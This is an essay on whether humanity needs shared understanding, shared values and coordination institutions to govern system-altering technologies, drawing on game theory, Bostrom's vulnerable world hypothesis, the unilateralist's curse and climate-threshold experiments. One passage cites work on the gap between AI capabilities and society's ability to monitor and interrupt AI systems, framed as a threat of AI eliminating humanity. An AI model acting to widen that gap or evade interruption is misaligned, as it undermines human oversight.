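# Shared understanding, shared values and coordination institutions as conditions for governing technologies that can alter global systems

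## The claim and its terms

A few technologies let a single state, company or laboratory change something most of humanity depends on, such as the climate, the biosphere or the security order. A common claim is that humanity cannot govern such technologies until it shares an understanding of them, agrees on what matters and can act together. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave one of the plainest recent versions on 1 July 2026, when a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts released its first report on artificial intelligence (AI). "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", he said, and he urged leaders to use the panel's evidence "to act together, and without delay" (United Nations, 2026).

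Governance here means the rules, bodies and habits, set by states or others, that decide whether and how people build and use a technology. Guterres's two sentences contain two conditions for it. The first is shared understanding, a common picture of what the technology does and how it could go wrong. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, expressed the same hope in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), that the report might bring UN member countries "together to the same reality". The second is coordination institutions, the treaties, agencies and standing practices through which separate actors choose a joint course and keep to it. Shared values, meaning agreement on what deserves protection and which risks are worth running, are usually included as a third condition. Guterres did not name them, though a call to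 act together implies some common purpose.

Other writers divide these conditions differently. Pollock, in *What does adequate collective sensemaking require?*, includes preferences in collective sense-making, the process by which a group forms a picture of its situation that is good enough to act on. His example is COVID-19. People had to work out how deadly the virus was and which experts to rely on, but they also had to decide how much risk of illness they would accept in order to work and see other people. Two people can agree on the death rate and still disagree about lockdowns, which is a reason to keep values separate from understanding. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, does not treat values as a separate condition. Its two conditions are enough knowledge to identify a good response and enough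 control to carry it out, where control covers technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Under this scheme, agreement on values could matter only by adding to political support, which can also come from other sources.

### Which technologies the claim covers

A system-altering technology is one that a single actor or a few actors can use to change a system that most of humanity depends on. Its effects are widespread and hard to reverse.

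Stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, is a clear case. Winds would carry the particles around the globe, and a single large state could probably pay for the aircraft. The effects of a short trial would reverse on their own, because the particles fall out within a year or two. But if a long programme had masked decades of greenhouse warming and then stopped, much of that warming would return within a decade or so.

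Social media is a borderline case. A few companies reach billions of people, and a change to one ranking system can alter what a large part of the world reads. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts smartphones and social media among the innovations whose risks depend mostly on how people and institutions respond to them. No single company decision causes the harm the way a fleet of spraying aircraft would cause the cooling. It is also unclear how reversible the effects are, because a company can change a feed overnight but the habits formed around it change slowly.

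A dangerous chemical plant falls outside the definition. The gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people. A few people caused it and the deaths were irreversible, but it did not alter the systems on which the rest of humanity depends, and one competent government could have prevented it.

Ordinary coal burning also falls outside the definition, for a different reason. It changes the climate through the acts of billions of people, none of whom can decide the outcome alone. This matters because much of what scholars know about coordination comes from climate treaties, where the difficulty is getting each actor to do enough, while the worry with aerosols is that one actor will do too much.

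### Three readings of "precondition"

On the strict reading, governance fails without the given factor. On the enabling reading, governance is still possible without it but is less likely or weaker. On the proportional reading, the need for it depends on how many actors hold destructive power. An understanding among three states may be enough if only those states hold such power, but it has to spread much further if any competent laboratory does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger take a position close to this last reading, arguing that technological power is growing faster than joint control over it.

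A single technology governed successfully without the factor would refute the strict reading, but not the enabling or proportional readings. The enabling reading would be wrong if, across similar technologies, those with the factor were governed no better than those without it. The proportional reading would be wrong if lacking the factor did no more damage when thousands of actors can use a technology than when three can.

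Civil nuclear power is a useful test of the claim. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes it as a case of weak knowledge and strong control. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of rare, complicated accidents, but competent organisations ran a fairly small number of plants and could build several layers of safety into each. The harm was far less than critics in the 1970s had feared. The article puts the projected cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. If "understanding" means a full grasp of the risk, this record counts against the strict reading. It does not count against the enabling reading, and according to the article such successes rebut only the most categorical statements of the problem. The record also gives the proportional reading some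 support, since control was strong partly because the danger was concentrated in few places.

A few decades of success prove little about the risk of a disaster that might come once in a thousand years. The same article discusses particle colliders, which a few physicists feared might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the risk, the experiments went ahead and nothing happened, but the article allows that humanity may simply have been lucky. A refutation based on such a case therefore depends on the judgement that luck played no part.

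### Shared by whom

It is beyond dispute, as the strict reading holds, that somebody has to notice a danger before anybody can act on it, but one engineer's private knowledge would meet that condition. The word "shared" makes the claim substantive, yet its defenders seldom specify who must share the understanding. It could be whole publics, the relevant experts, the officials who write the rules, or only the few actors able to use the technology.

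The UN panel's report is aimed mainly at officials. Its co-chairs described it as a common baseline for all governments, not just those of the few countries that develop AI, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded. That aim responds to an imbalance in AI development, whose leading developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", as the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar told UN News (2026). If only the users of a technology need a shared understanding of it, then the agreement that matters for AI is between a few companies and two governments, and other states matter mainly because they can put pressure on them.

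Officials can also share an understanding that is wrong or that serves someone else's interests. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies US hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, examining how companies use their advantage in information and expertise to shape how legislators understand the technology. The advantage is greatest early on, when, according to the think tank Demos Helsinki, a technology's developers may be the only people who know its likely effects. Even they may each have only part of the relevant knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that no single agent knows everything needed to act responsibly.

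Small groups have restrained a risky technology without needing the wider public to share their understanding of it first. When biologists first learned to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, a moratorium held the work back while experts assessed the danger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits this partly to a small, closely connected community of researchers. The case doesn't show whether such a group could have restrained a technology with thousands of users, and the proportional reading depends on that question.

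### Two games

Coordination capacity is the ability of separate actors to choose a joint course and keep to it, even when tempted to defect. How much they need depends on what each would gain by defecting. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* gives an example with two countries. Each can cut its emissions, at a cost of 4, or carry on as before. If only one cuts, both receive a climate benefit of 3. If both cut, each receives 5. Each cell below gives country A's result first and country B's second.

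| | B cuts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| **A carries on** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 3 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by carrying on. A does better by carrying on in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so they end with 0 each when they could have had 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Better understanding does not help the two countries here, because they can both understand the table perfectly and still both carry on.

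Now add a catastrophe that costs each country 3 unless both cut. Every cell loses 3 except the one in which both do.

| | B cuts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| **A carries on** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B cuts, A now gets 1 by cutting and 0 by carrying on, so A cuts too. If B carries on, A still does better by carrying on (−3) than by cutting (−4). This is a coordination game, in which each actor wants to cooperate provided that enough others do. It has two stable outcomes, a good one where both cut and a bad one where both carry on. Any shared loss greater than 2 turns the first table into this kind of game. The same numbers can describe two rivals with a dangerous technology, if "cut" stands for holding back and the catastrophe follows when either of them goes ahead.

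Greater fear of the catastrophe reduces the trust each side needs before it will cut. The bad outcome remains possible, because cutting alone averts nothing and lowers a country's payoff by 1 however large the catastrophe. Write L for the shared loss and p for the probability that A assigns to B's cutting. A does better by cutting when p is greater than 1/(L − 1). If L is 3, A must think B more likely than not to cut, while if L is 11, a probability just over one in ten is enough. The result now depends on each side's beliefs about the other, so shared understanding matters in a way it did not in the prisoner's dilemma. Each country has to know the size of the loss and be confident that the other knows it too. The ideal is common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

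*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analysed a version with many countries and a known threshold, beyond which a gradual change brings a sudden, large loss. Barrett concluded that where the loss far exceeds the cost of avoiding it, a treaty only has to steer countries towards the better of the two outcomes, and "nature herself enforces" it. He contrasted this with an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which groups of six students, each holding €40, had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. If a group fell short, each member had a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. If everyone paid €2 a round, each player was certain to keep €20, whereas if no one paid, each would keep an average of €4. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, although every player knew exactly what it was. Barrett attributed the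 failures mainly to a rule that barred players from communicating.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies does more damage to coordination. Suppose that in the two-country example the chance of losing 3 is three in four if neither country cuts, one in two if one cuts and one in four if both do. Each cut then removes only 0.75 of expected loss, while its net cost in the first table is at least 1. Each country again does better by not cutting, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. In Barrett's model too, uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse, whereas uncertainty about the size of the loss matters little. The understanding that helps most here is therefore fairly precise knowledge of where the threshold lies, which a general sense of alarm cannot replace.

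### The Collingridge dilemma

Exact understanding is hardest to get when a technology is new. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this the centre of his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

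Collingridge's example was the motor car, as retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but cities, jobs and other industries have grown up around the car, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. He thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy and instead recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily.

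Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, since knowledge comes in degrees. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the related point that regulators can often recognise harm early when a new technology causes it by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. The difficult cases are those in which the route is new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, long thought harmless, were destroying stratospheric ozone.

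The dilemma is sharper for system-altering technologies, because the remedy of learning from mistakes depends on the mistakes being small. The same article counts late regulation of pollution as a success only where nature can absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing. A technology that is hard to reverse may not allow a second attempt. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* describes a similar problem for AI. Governments need science to guide their rules, but the science may become conclusive only after it is too late to act usefully.

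Collingridge's argument is hard to reconcile with Guterres's sentence. If governance strictly requires clear understanding, and clear understanding always comes too late to steer a technology, then no new technology can come under control in time. But recombinant DNA research did come under control in time, through a moratorium that began while experts still disagreed about the danger. So either useful understanding can come earlier than Collingridge allowed, or governance can start with less understanding than Guterres's wording suggests.

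## The argument that technological power outruns joint control

Unlike the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research, the people able to use a dangerous technology may be numerous, or rivals, or both. The argument that humanity cannot govern such technologies without shared understanding, shared values and coordination institutions has four premises:

1. Some technologies let a few actors harm a system on which most of humanity depends.
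2. The power to do such harm spreads faster than control over it.
3. If the actors who hold this power do not coordinate, they will not all hold back.
4. Holding back together takes shared understanding, shared values and coordination institutions.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger. Only premise 4 mentions the supposed preconditions, so someone can accept that the danger is real and still reject the claim.

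### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known account of the danger is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck.

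In Bostrom's main example, nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. A government that believed him could have closed the physics departments, but it could not have given its reason, and the expelled students would have tried to guess it. After a few cities had been destroyed, there might have been enough support for a ban on glass and batteries, but people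 would have hidden some, and shards of glass would have remained for years. The people and institutions in this story are the same as in real history, and the only difference is the physics, which nobody chose.

The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The default condition has three features:

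- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors.
- Limited global governance: no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

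Bostrom counts diverse motivations as part of the problem, but he doesn't propose shared values as a general solution. Where a technology is easy enough for individuals to use, he thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation. Suppose that 1,000 of them exist, and that the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000, and the chance of that is about 10 per cent. If a million such people exist, the same reasoning gives a chance of about 5 per cent. Better motives would do more good among a handful of states. Two nuclear powers that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear from a weapon that rewarded striking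 first. But Bostrom's main remedies, near-total policing and strong global governance, do not reduce the diversity of motives.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, which includes the easy bomb, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. His example is a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's missiles and submarines by striking first, so that fear alone might have led either to attack. In Type-2b, many actors each do a little damage for ordinary gain, as people would be doing now if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Like coal burning, this falls outside the definition of a system-altering technology.

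Type-0 is an accident that even fully coordinated actors would have caused, because they were wrong about the risk. Preventing it would take better knowledge rather than treaties. Bostrom's example of such a mistake is the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States exploded an early hydrogen bomb. Its designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, had earlier calculated correctly that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

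Nobody has shown that a black ball exists, and Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question. He claims only that, on present evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. But premise 1 does not depend on the whole hypothesis. If "a few actors" means states, the premise is already true, since the two superpowers had some 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilisation.

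It remains unproven that a technology could give comparable power to a small private group. Bostrom compares two imaginary cases. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make in a year a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. The effort is the same in both cases, but a pathogen spreads by itself, which suggests looking for such a technology among things that can spread. The proportional reading is strongest if something like the pathogen is possible.

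### Whether control falls behind

Bostrom's case for premise 2 rests largely on how long states take to agree. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain a proposal, settle its terms and set up the bodies to run it. One government may also change its mind while the others wait for a holdout. A danger can develop much faster. Bostrom imagines a blogger who explains how anybody could turn a laboratory's published result into a means of mass destruction, which might leave governments only hours or days to respond. He therefore doubts that the world can wait for a danger to become clear before building controls.

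However, institutions have adapted to dangerous inventions before. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group is thought to have ever had one. Bostrom credits this partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

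One reply is that nuclear weapons have been controlled in good part because fissile material is hard to make, and the next technology may have no such bottleneck. Another draws on *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), in which Yang and Sandberg point out that societies often form institutions only after a disaster, which may be unacceptable for the gravest risks. That is a good reason not to infer too much from past successes, but it does not show that control is now falling behind.

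Nobody can directly measure whether technological power is outrunning joint control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the "capability-control gap" for AI as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. Safeguards may still be more than sufficient, while a gap that has stayed the same for years may have been unsafe all along. Premise 2 is therefore more useful as a question about one technology at a time than as a general law. For a single technology, people can at least compare how quickly access is spreading with how long a particular safeguard takes to set up.

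### Metacrisis theory

Schmachtenberger gives a more general reason to expect control to lag. According to *Metacrisis*, an overview of how various writers use the word, he holds that ecological destruction, nuclear war and threats from AI have common structural causes, which he calls "generator functions". He has presented this argument largely in recorded conversations, such as the Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 2* (2022). He is a founding member of the project, which aims to improve public sense-making.

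Perverse economic incentives are one such cause. Another is the multipolar trap, in effect a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In an example from the overview, one AI company adopts a culture of wisdom and careful safety work, and a faster rival takes its market. Better values inside the first company would not prevent this, because the competition would remain. If Schmachtenberger is right, a treaty on any one technology leaves in place the incentives that will produce the next dangerous technology.

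He expects rising technological power to push the world towards one of two bad outcomes, or "attractors", a term from the study of complex systems for states towards which a system tends to move. Conversational Leadership, a website that carries his talks, summarises them as chaotic breakdown and oppressive authoritarian control. The usual way of avoiding either one makes the other more likely. The P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* describes the first half of this problem as "Flee the chaos and you build the cage". Bostrom's remedies carry this risk, and he admits that a despot could use a surveillance system built to prevent catastrophe.

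Schmachtenberger's alternative is a "third attractor", a civilisation that coordinates globally without central control, distributes power and grows stronger under stress. He calls it an attractor because he thinks the present system could realistically develop into it. He cites Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as a step in that direction.

Critics can fairly say that the theory is hard to test, because almost any crisis can be traced to bad incentives in hindsight, and that it yields few specific policies. *Metacrisis* also describes rival theories that trace much the same crises to different root causes. The philosopher of education Zak Stein thinks the root cause is how one generation passes its culture to the next. Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study energy and the economy, thinks it is the clash between a fossil-fuelled economy and physical limits. The theologian John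 Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame liberalism. A list of crises cannot show which theory is right. Some writers combine "inner" causes such as culture with "outer" ones such as markets, which makes the theory even harder to refute.

The multipolar trap, at least, is testable. Experimenters can set up games that model it, change the incentives and see whether people behave differently. But economists already knew this mechanism as a coordination failure, and testing it does not establish that separate dangers share a cause so deep that nobody can deal with them one at a time. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons while states and companies went on competing, which suggests that a well-designed rule can remove one danger without changing the whole system.

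### The unilateralist's curse

Premise 3 can hold even when every actor means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. All of them care about the common good. Each makes its own estimate, with some random error, of whether the release would do more good than harm. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth is more optimistic and goes ahead, so the most favourable estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

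Suppose the release would in fact be harmful, and each country has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that one country gets it right is 0.95. The chance that all twenty do is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or about 64 per cent. With three countries it would be 14 per cent, and with a hundred it would be over 99 per cent. Nobody in the example has become more reckless. Only the number of actors has changed, which makes this the clearest theoretical support for the proportional reading.

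The figure depends on the governments' errors being independent. If all twenty relied on one climate model and always erred together, the chance of a release would be 5 per cent again. Real governments are somewhere in between, since they read much of the same science but have different advisers and interests.

One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people there could have carried out in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin introduced one or two dozen from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

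The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block a good initiative. If a beneficial treaty needs ratification by twenty governments, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore prevent a good deal of useful action as well as rash action.

States have sometimes given up weapons without waiting for others, which counts against premise 3. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ended the US programme to develop them for attack and ordered the stockpile destroyed. No treaty required him to do this. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, opened for signature only in 1972, and the US decision helped lead to it.

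This shows that a great power can hold back alone, even during an arms race. But it is consistent with premise 3, that uncoordinated actors will not *all* hold back, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States also gave up fairly little. It had a large nuclear arsenal and little need for a second means of mass killing, especially one that was hard to control once released, so it could expect to gain from giving the weapons up whatever the Soviet Union did. The case is much weaker evidence about whether a state would give up a technology it believes it needs to keep up with a rival.

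A different objection is that people who act without permission have often done good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues this and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against publishing them.

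Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that earlier societies may have deferred too much to authority, and that a bias towards acting alone may have partly corrected this. Neither reply is conclusive, and in most of science and politics the objection is a good reason not to demand conformity.

The objection is much weaker for system-altering technologies. Australia survived the rabbits and the United States survived the leak, so both could learn from what followed. The harm from one mistaken release of a dangerous pathogen might outweigh the benefits of any number of acts of defiance.

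### What holding back together would take

Yang and Sandberg offer a broad version of premise 4, proposing to treat collective intelligence, a group's ability to process scattered information well and use it to solve problems, as general infrastructure against catastrophe. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps whichever way the wind blows. In the research they review, some small groups outperform others across very different tasks, and a single factor explains 43 per cent of the variation in performance. How members interact, such as whether they take roughly equal turns speaking, matters more than how clever each member is.

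Like Schmachtenberger, they look for something that would help against many dangers at once. But they think "coordination problem" is too narrow a description, because it usually assumes a few types of actor with fixed rules and draws attention to failure. They see differences in what people know and want as a source of strength if the group has a good way of combining them. Their example is a school of fish. Each fish prefers its own direction, but the school responds to more of its surroundings than any one fish can sense.

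The comparison works better for knowledge than for motives. A fish gains by staying with the school even when it disagrees about the route, but a country in a prisoner's dilemma gains by leaving the agreement. Pooling information would not remove that temptation or restrain someone who wanted the catastrophe. Most of the evidence also comes from routine work such as brainstorming and medical diagnosis, and Yang and Sandberg say researchers still need to test whether the findings hold in emergencies.

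The unilateralist's curse raises a harder problem for premise 4. The twenty countries in the example are subject to the curse even though they all value the common good, so sharing a general value of that kind is not enough. Sharing all their information might bring their estimates together, but Bostrom and colleagues note that well-briefed people often still disagree. They therefore also consider rules that work without agreement about the facts, such as a majority vote that everyone promises to respect. Another rule, offered as an illustration and not as a serious policy, is to let the tallest person decide. In their model, even this arbitrary rule removes most of the loss from the curse, because the most optimistic actor no longer decides automatically. The actors don't need to agree on whether the act is dangerous, but they must all accept the rule and follow it even when the decision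 goes against them.

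## What has to be understood in common, and by whom

Even a simple rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, works only if each actor expects the others to obey it. That expectation is one form of shared understanding, and it differs from agreement that a danger is real. For example, several towns might surround a lake held back by an ageing dam, each able to pump out water at its own expense. They may all believe the dam could burst but not know the threshold, the water level at which it would. Each town also has to judge whether the others will pump, because pumping alone would waste its money. Even if every town is right about all of this, each may doubt that the others are, and then the facts are not common knowledge.

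### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) is the standard demonstration that private certainty on both sides may not be enough for them to act together. In a version with two governments, A and B, there is usually no danger, and both do best to carry on as normal. Occasionally there is a danger. If both governments then act, each gains 1. If only one acts, it loses 2. A government that does nothing gets 0.

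Only A can detect the danger. When it does, its computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each government can see only how many messages its own computer has sent.

Suppose A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at about 50.25 per cent, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message has arrived. If the message got lost, B will not act, since a government that has heard nothing has good reason to think that nothing is wrong. Even if B would certainly act on receiving the message, acting is worth to A only

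0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51.

A therefore does nothing. Now suppose B's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply. By the same arithmetic, the confirmation was probably lost. A would then be in the position just described and would do nothing, so B does nothing either. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Even after fifty each way, when both governments know about the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, neither acts.

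This depends on the stakes. If each government gained 3 from joint action, acting after one unanswered message would be worth about 0.49 to A, and the two could rely on each other. It also depends on both governments reasoning through every step. People seldom reason that far, and officials with a hundred confirmations would probably act.

Coordination also depends on how the players are informed. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can then coordinate without common knowledge, provided messages rarely fail. Suppose the mediator sends each government one message, which fails one time in a hundred. A government that receives the message can be 99 per cent sure that the other has too. If both act when they receive it, the expected payoff from acting is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97.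 With these payoffs, acting would remain worthwhile until a third of messages failed.

Actors can therefore act jointly without common knowledge, as long as each is confident enough that the others have heard the same thing and will act on it. One announcement to everybody may provide more of that confidence than a hundred private confirmations. *Faulty Communication* finds that the breakdown also occurs when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. This is a reason to present a scientific panel's report, for example, to all governments at once.

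### How precisely actors must know the threshold

Barrett's model predicted that uncertainty about a threshold's location would make cooperation collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty this takes in an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, split into fifty groups of ten (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014). Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, which the 10-cent chips alone could not reach, each member lost €15.

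Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither were binding. After five practice rounds in changing groups, the students played once for money. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, from which a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed, with every value equally likely.

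| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With the 140–160 range, even the best group reached only 139 chips, one short of having any chance. One group facing the 100–200 range had a 7 per cent chance, and the other nine had none.

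The sharp break between the second and third rows follows from the price of a chip. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the range is ten chips wide, each extra chip within it removes a tenth of the risk of losing €15, which is worth €1.50, so a player gains by buying it. If the range is twenty chips wide, the same chip is worth only 75 cents, less than its net cost. The break-even width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The players are in a coordination game below that width and a prisoner's dilemma above it. Doubling the loss would double the break-even width, so the precision actors need depends on how much they stand to lose.

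As the range widened from zero to 100 chips, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.8 chips, but the average contribution fell by half. At the widest range, players could learn little from each other's pledges.

In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), uncertainty about the size of the loss did no such damage, as Barrett's model also predicted. The results for the known threshold and the widest range also come from that experiment.

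### Warnings that arrive late

Outside the laboratory, a precise estimate would probably come only after years of vague ones. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested that sequence on 240 staff and students at an Australian university. They used Milinski's ten-round game for groups of six, gave each player $40, and added proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. A group that fell short was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money.

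Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. At the start of round 6, ten of the thirty unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten that it lay between $108 and $132. The last ten learned nothing new.

| What the groups knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
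|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109.40 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124.20 | 70% | 61% |

The third column compares all the groups with the same $120 target. The last column uses the range each group faced, so a group that paid $120 without knowing the threshold gets a 50 per cent chance.

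The wide warning made little difference. After the narrow one, groups paid more in the second half of the game than groups with no warning (p = 0.002, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the warning had no effect). The difference in success, 70 per cent against 30, could well be chance (p = 0.18), because there were only ten groups in each condition.

The players' incentives explain why the narrow warning helped but left many groups short. Suppose a player expects to have about $20 left, of which $18 is at risk. When the range is $24 wide, one more dollar in the fund lowers the chance of losing that $18 by about 4 percentage points, which is worth about 75 cents to the player. A dollar kept is worth a full dollar if the group succeeds but only 10 cents if it fails. If success and failure are equally likely, a kept dollar is worth 55 cents on average, so the player does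 better by paying it in. But each payment makes success more likely, which raises the value of the dollars the player keeps. In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, players stop gaining from further payments when the total reaches about $125, where the chance of disaster is still around 30 per cent. The groups paid $124 on average. Paying $22 per person, $2 more than the fair share, would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid that much.

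Narrow ranges helped in both experiments, but the results do not support a general percentage. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a warning may need to narrow the uncertainty to somewhere between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold, but the two experiments do not use the same scale. They label Barrett and Dannenberg's 145–155 range "10%", although it extends only about 3 per cent either side of 150, while their own $108–$132 range extends 10 per cent either side of $120. Measured that way, Barrett and Dannenberg's 10 per cent range is 135–165, and every group given that range failed.

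A known threshold can also be too demanding. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell later ran a similar game online with 750 people in groups of five, giving each player 40 tokens. When players knew the threshold was 100 tokens, all 25 groups reached it. When they knew it was 150, three-quarters of the group's tokens, only 64 per cent of groups did.

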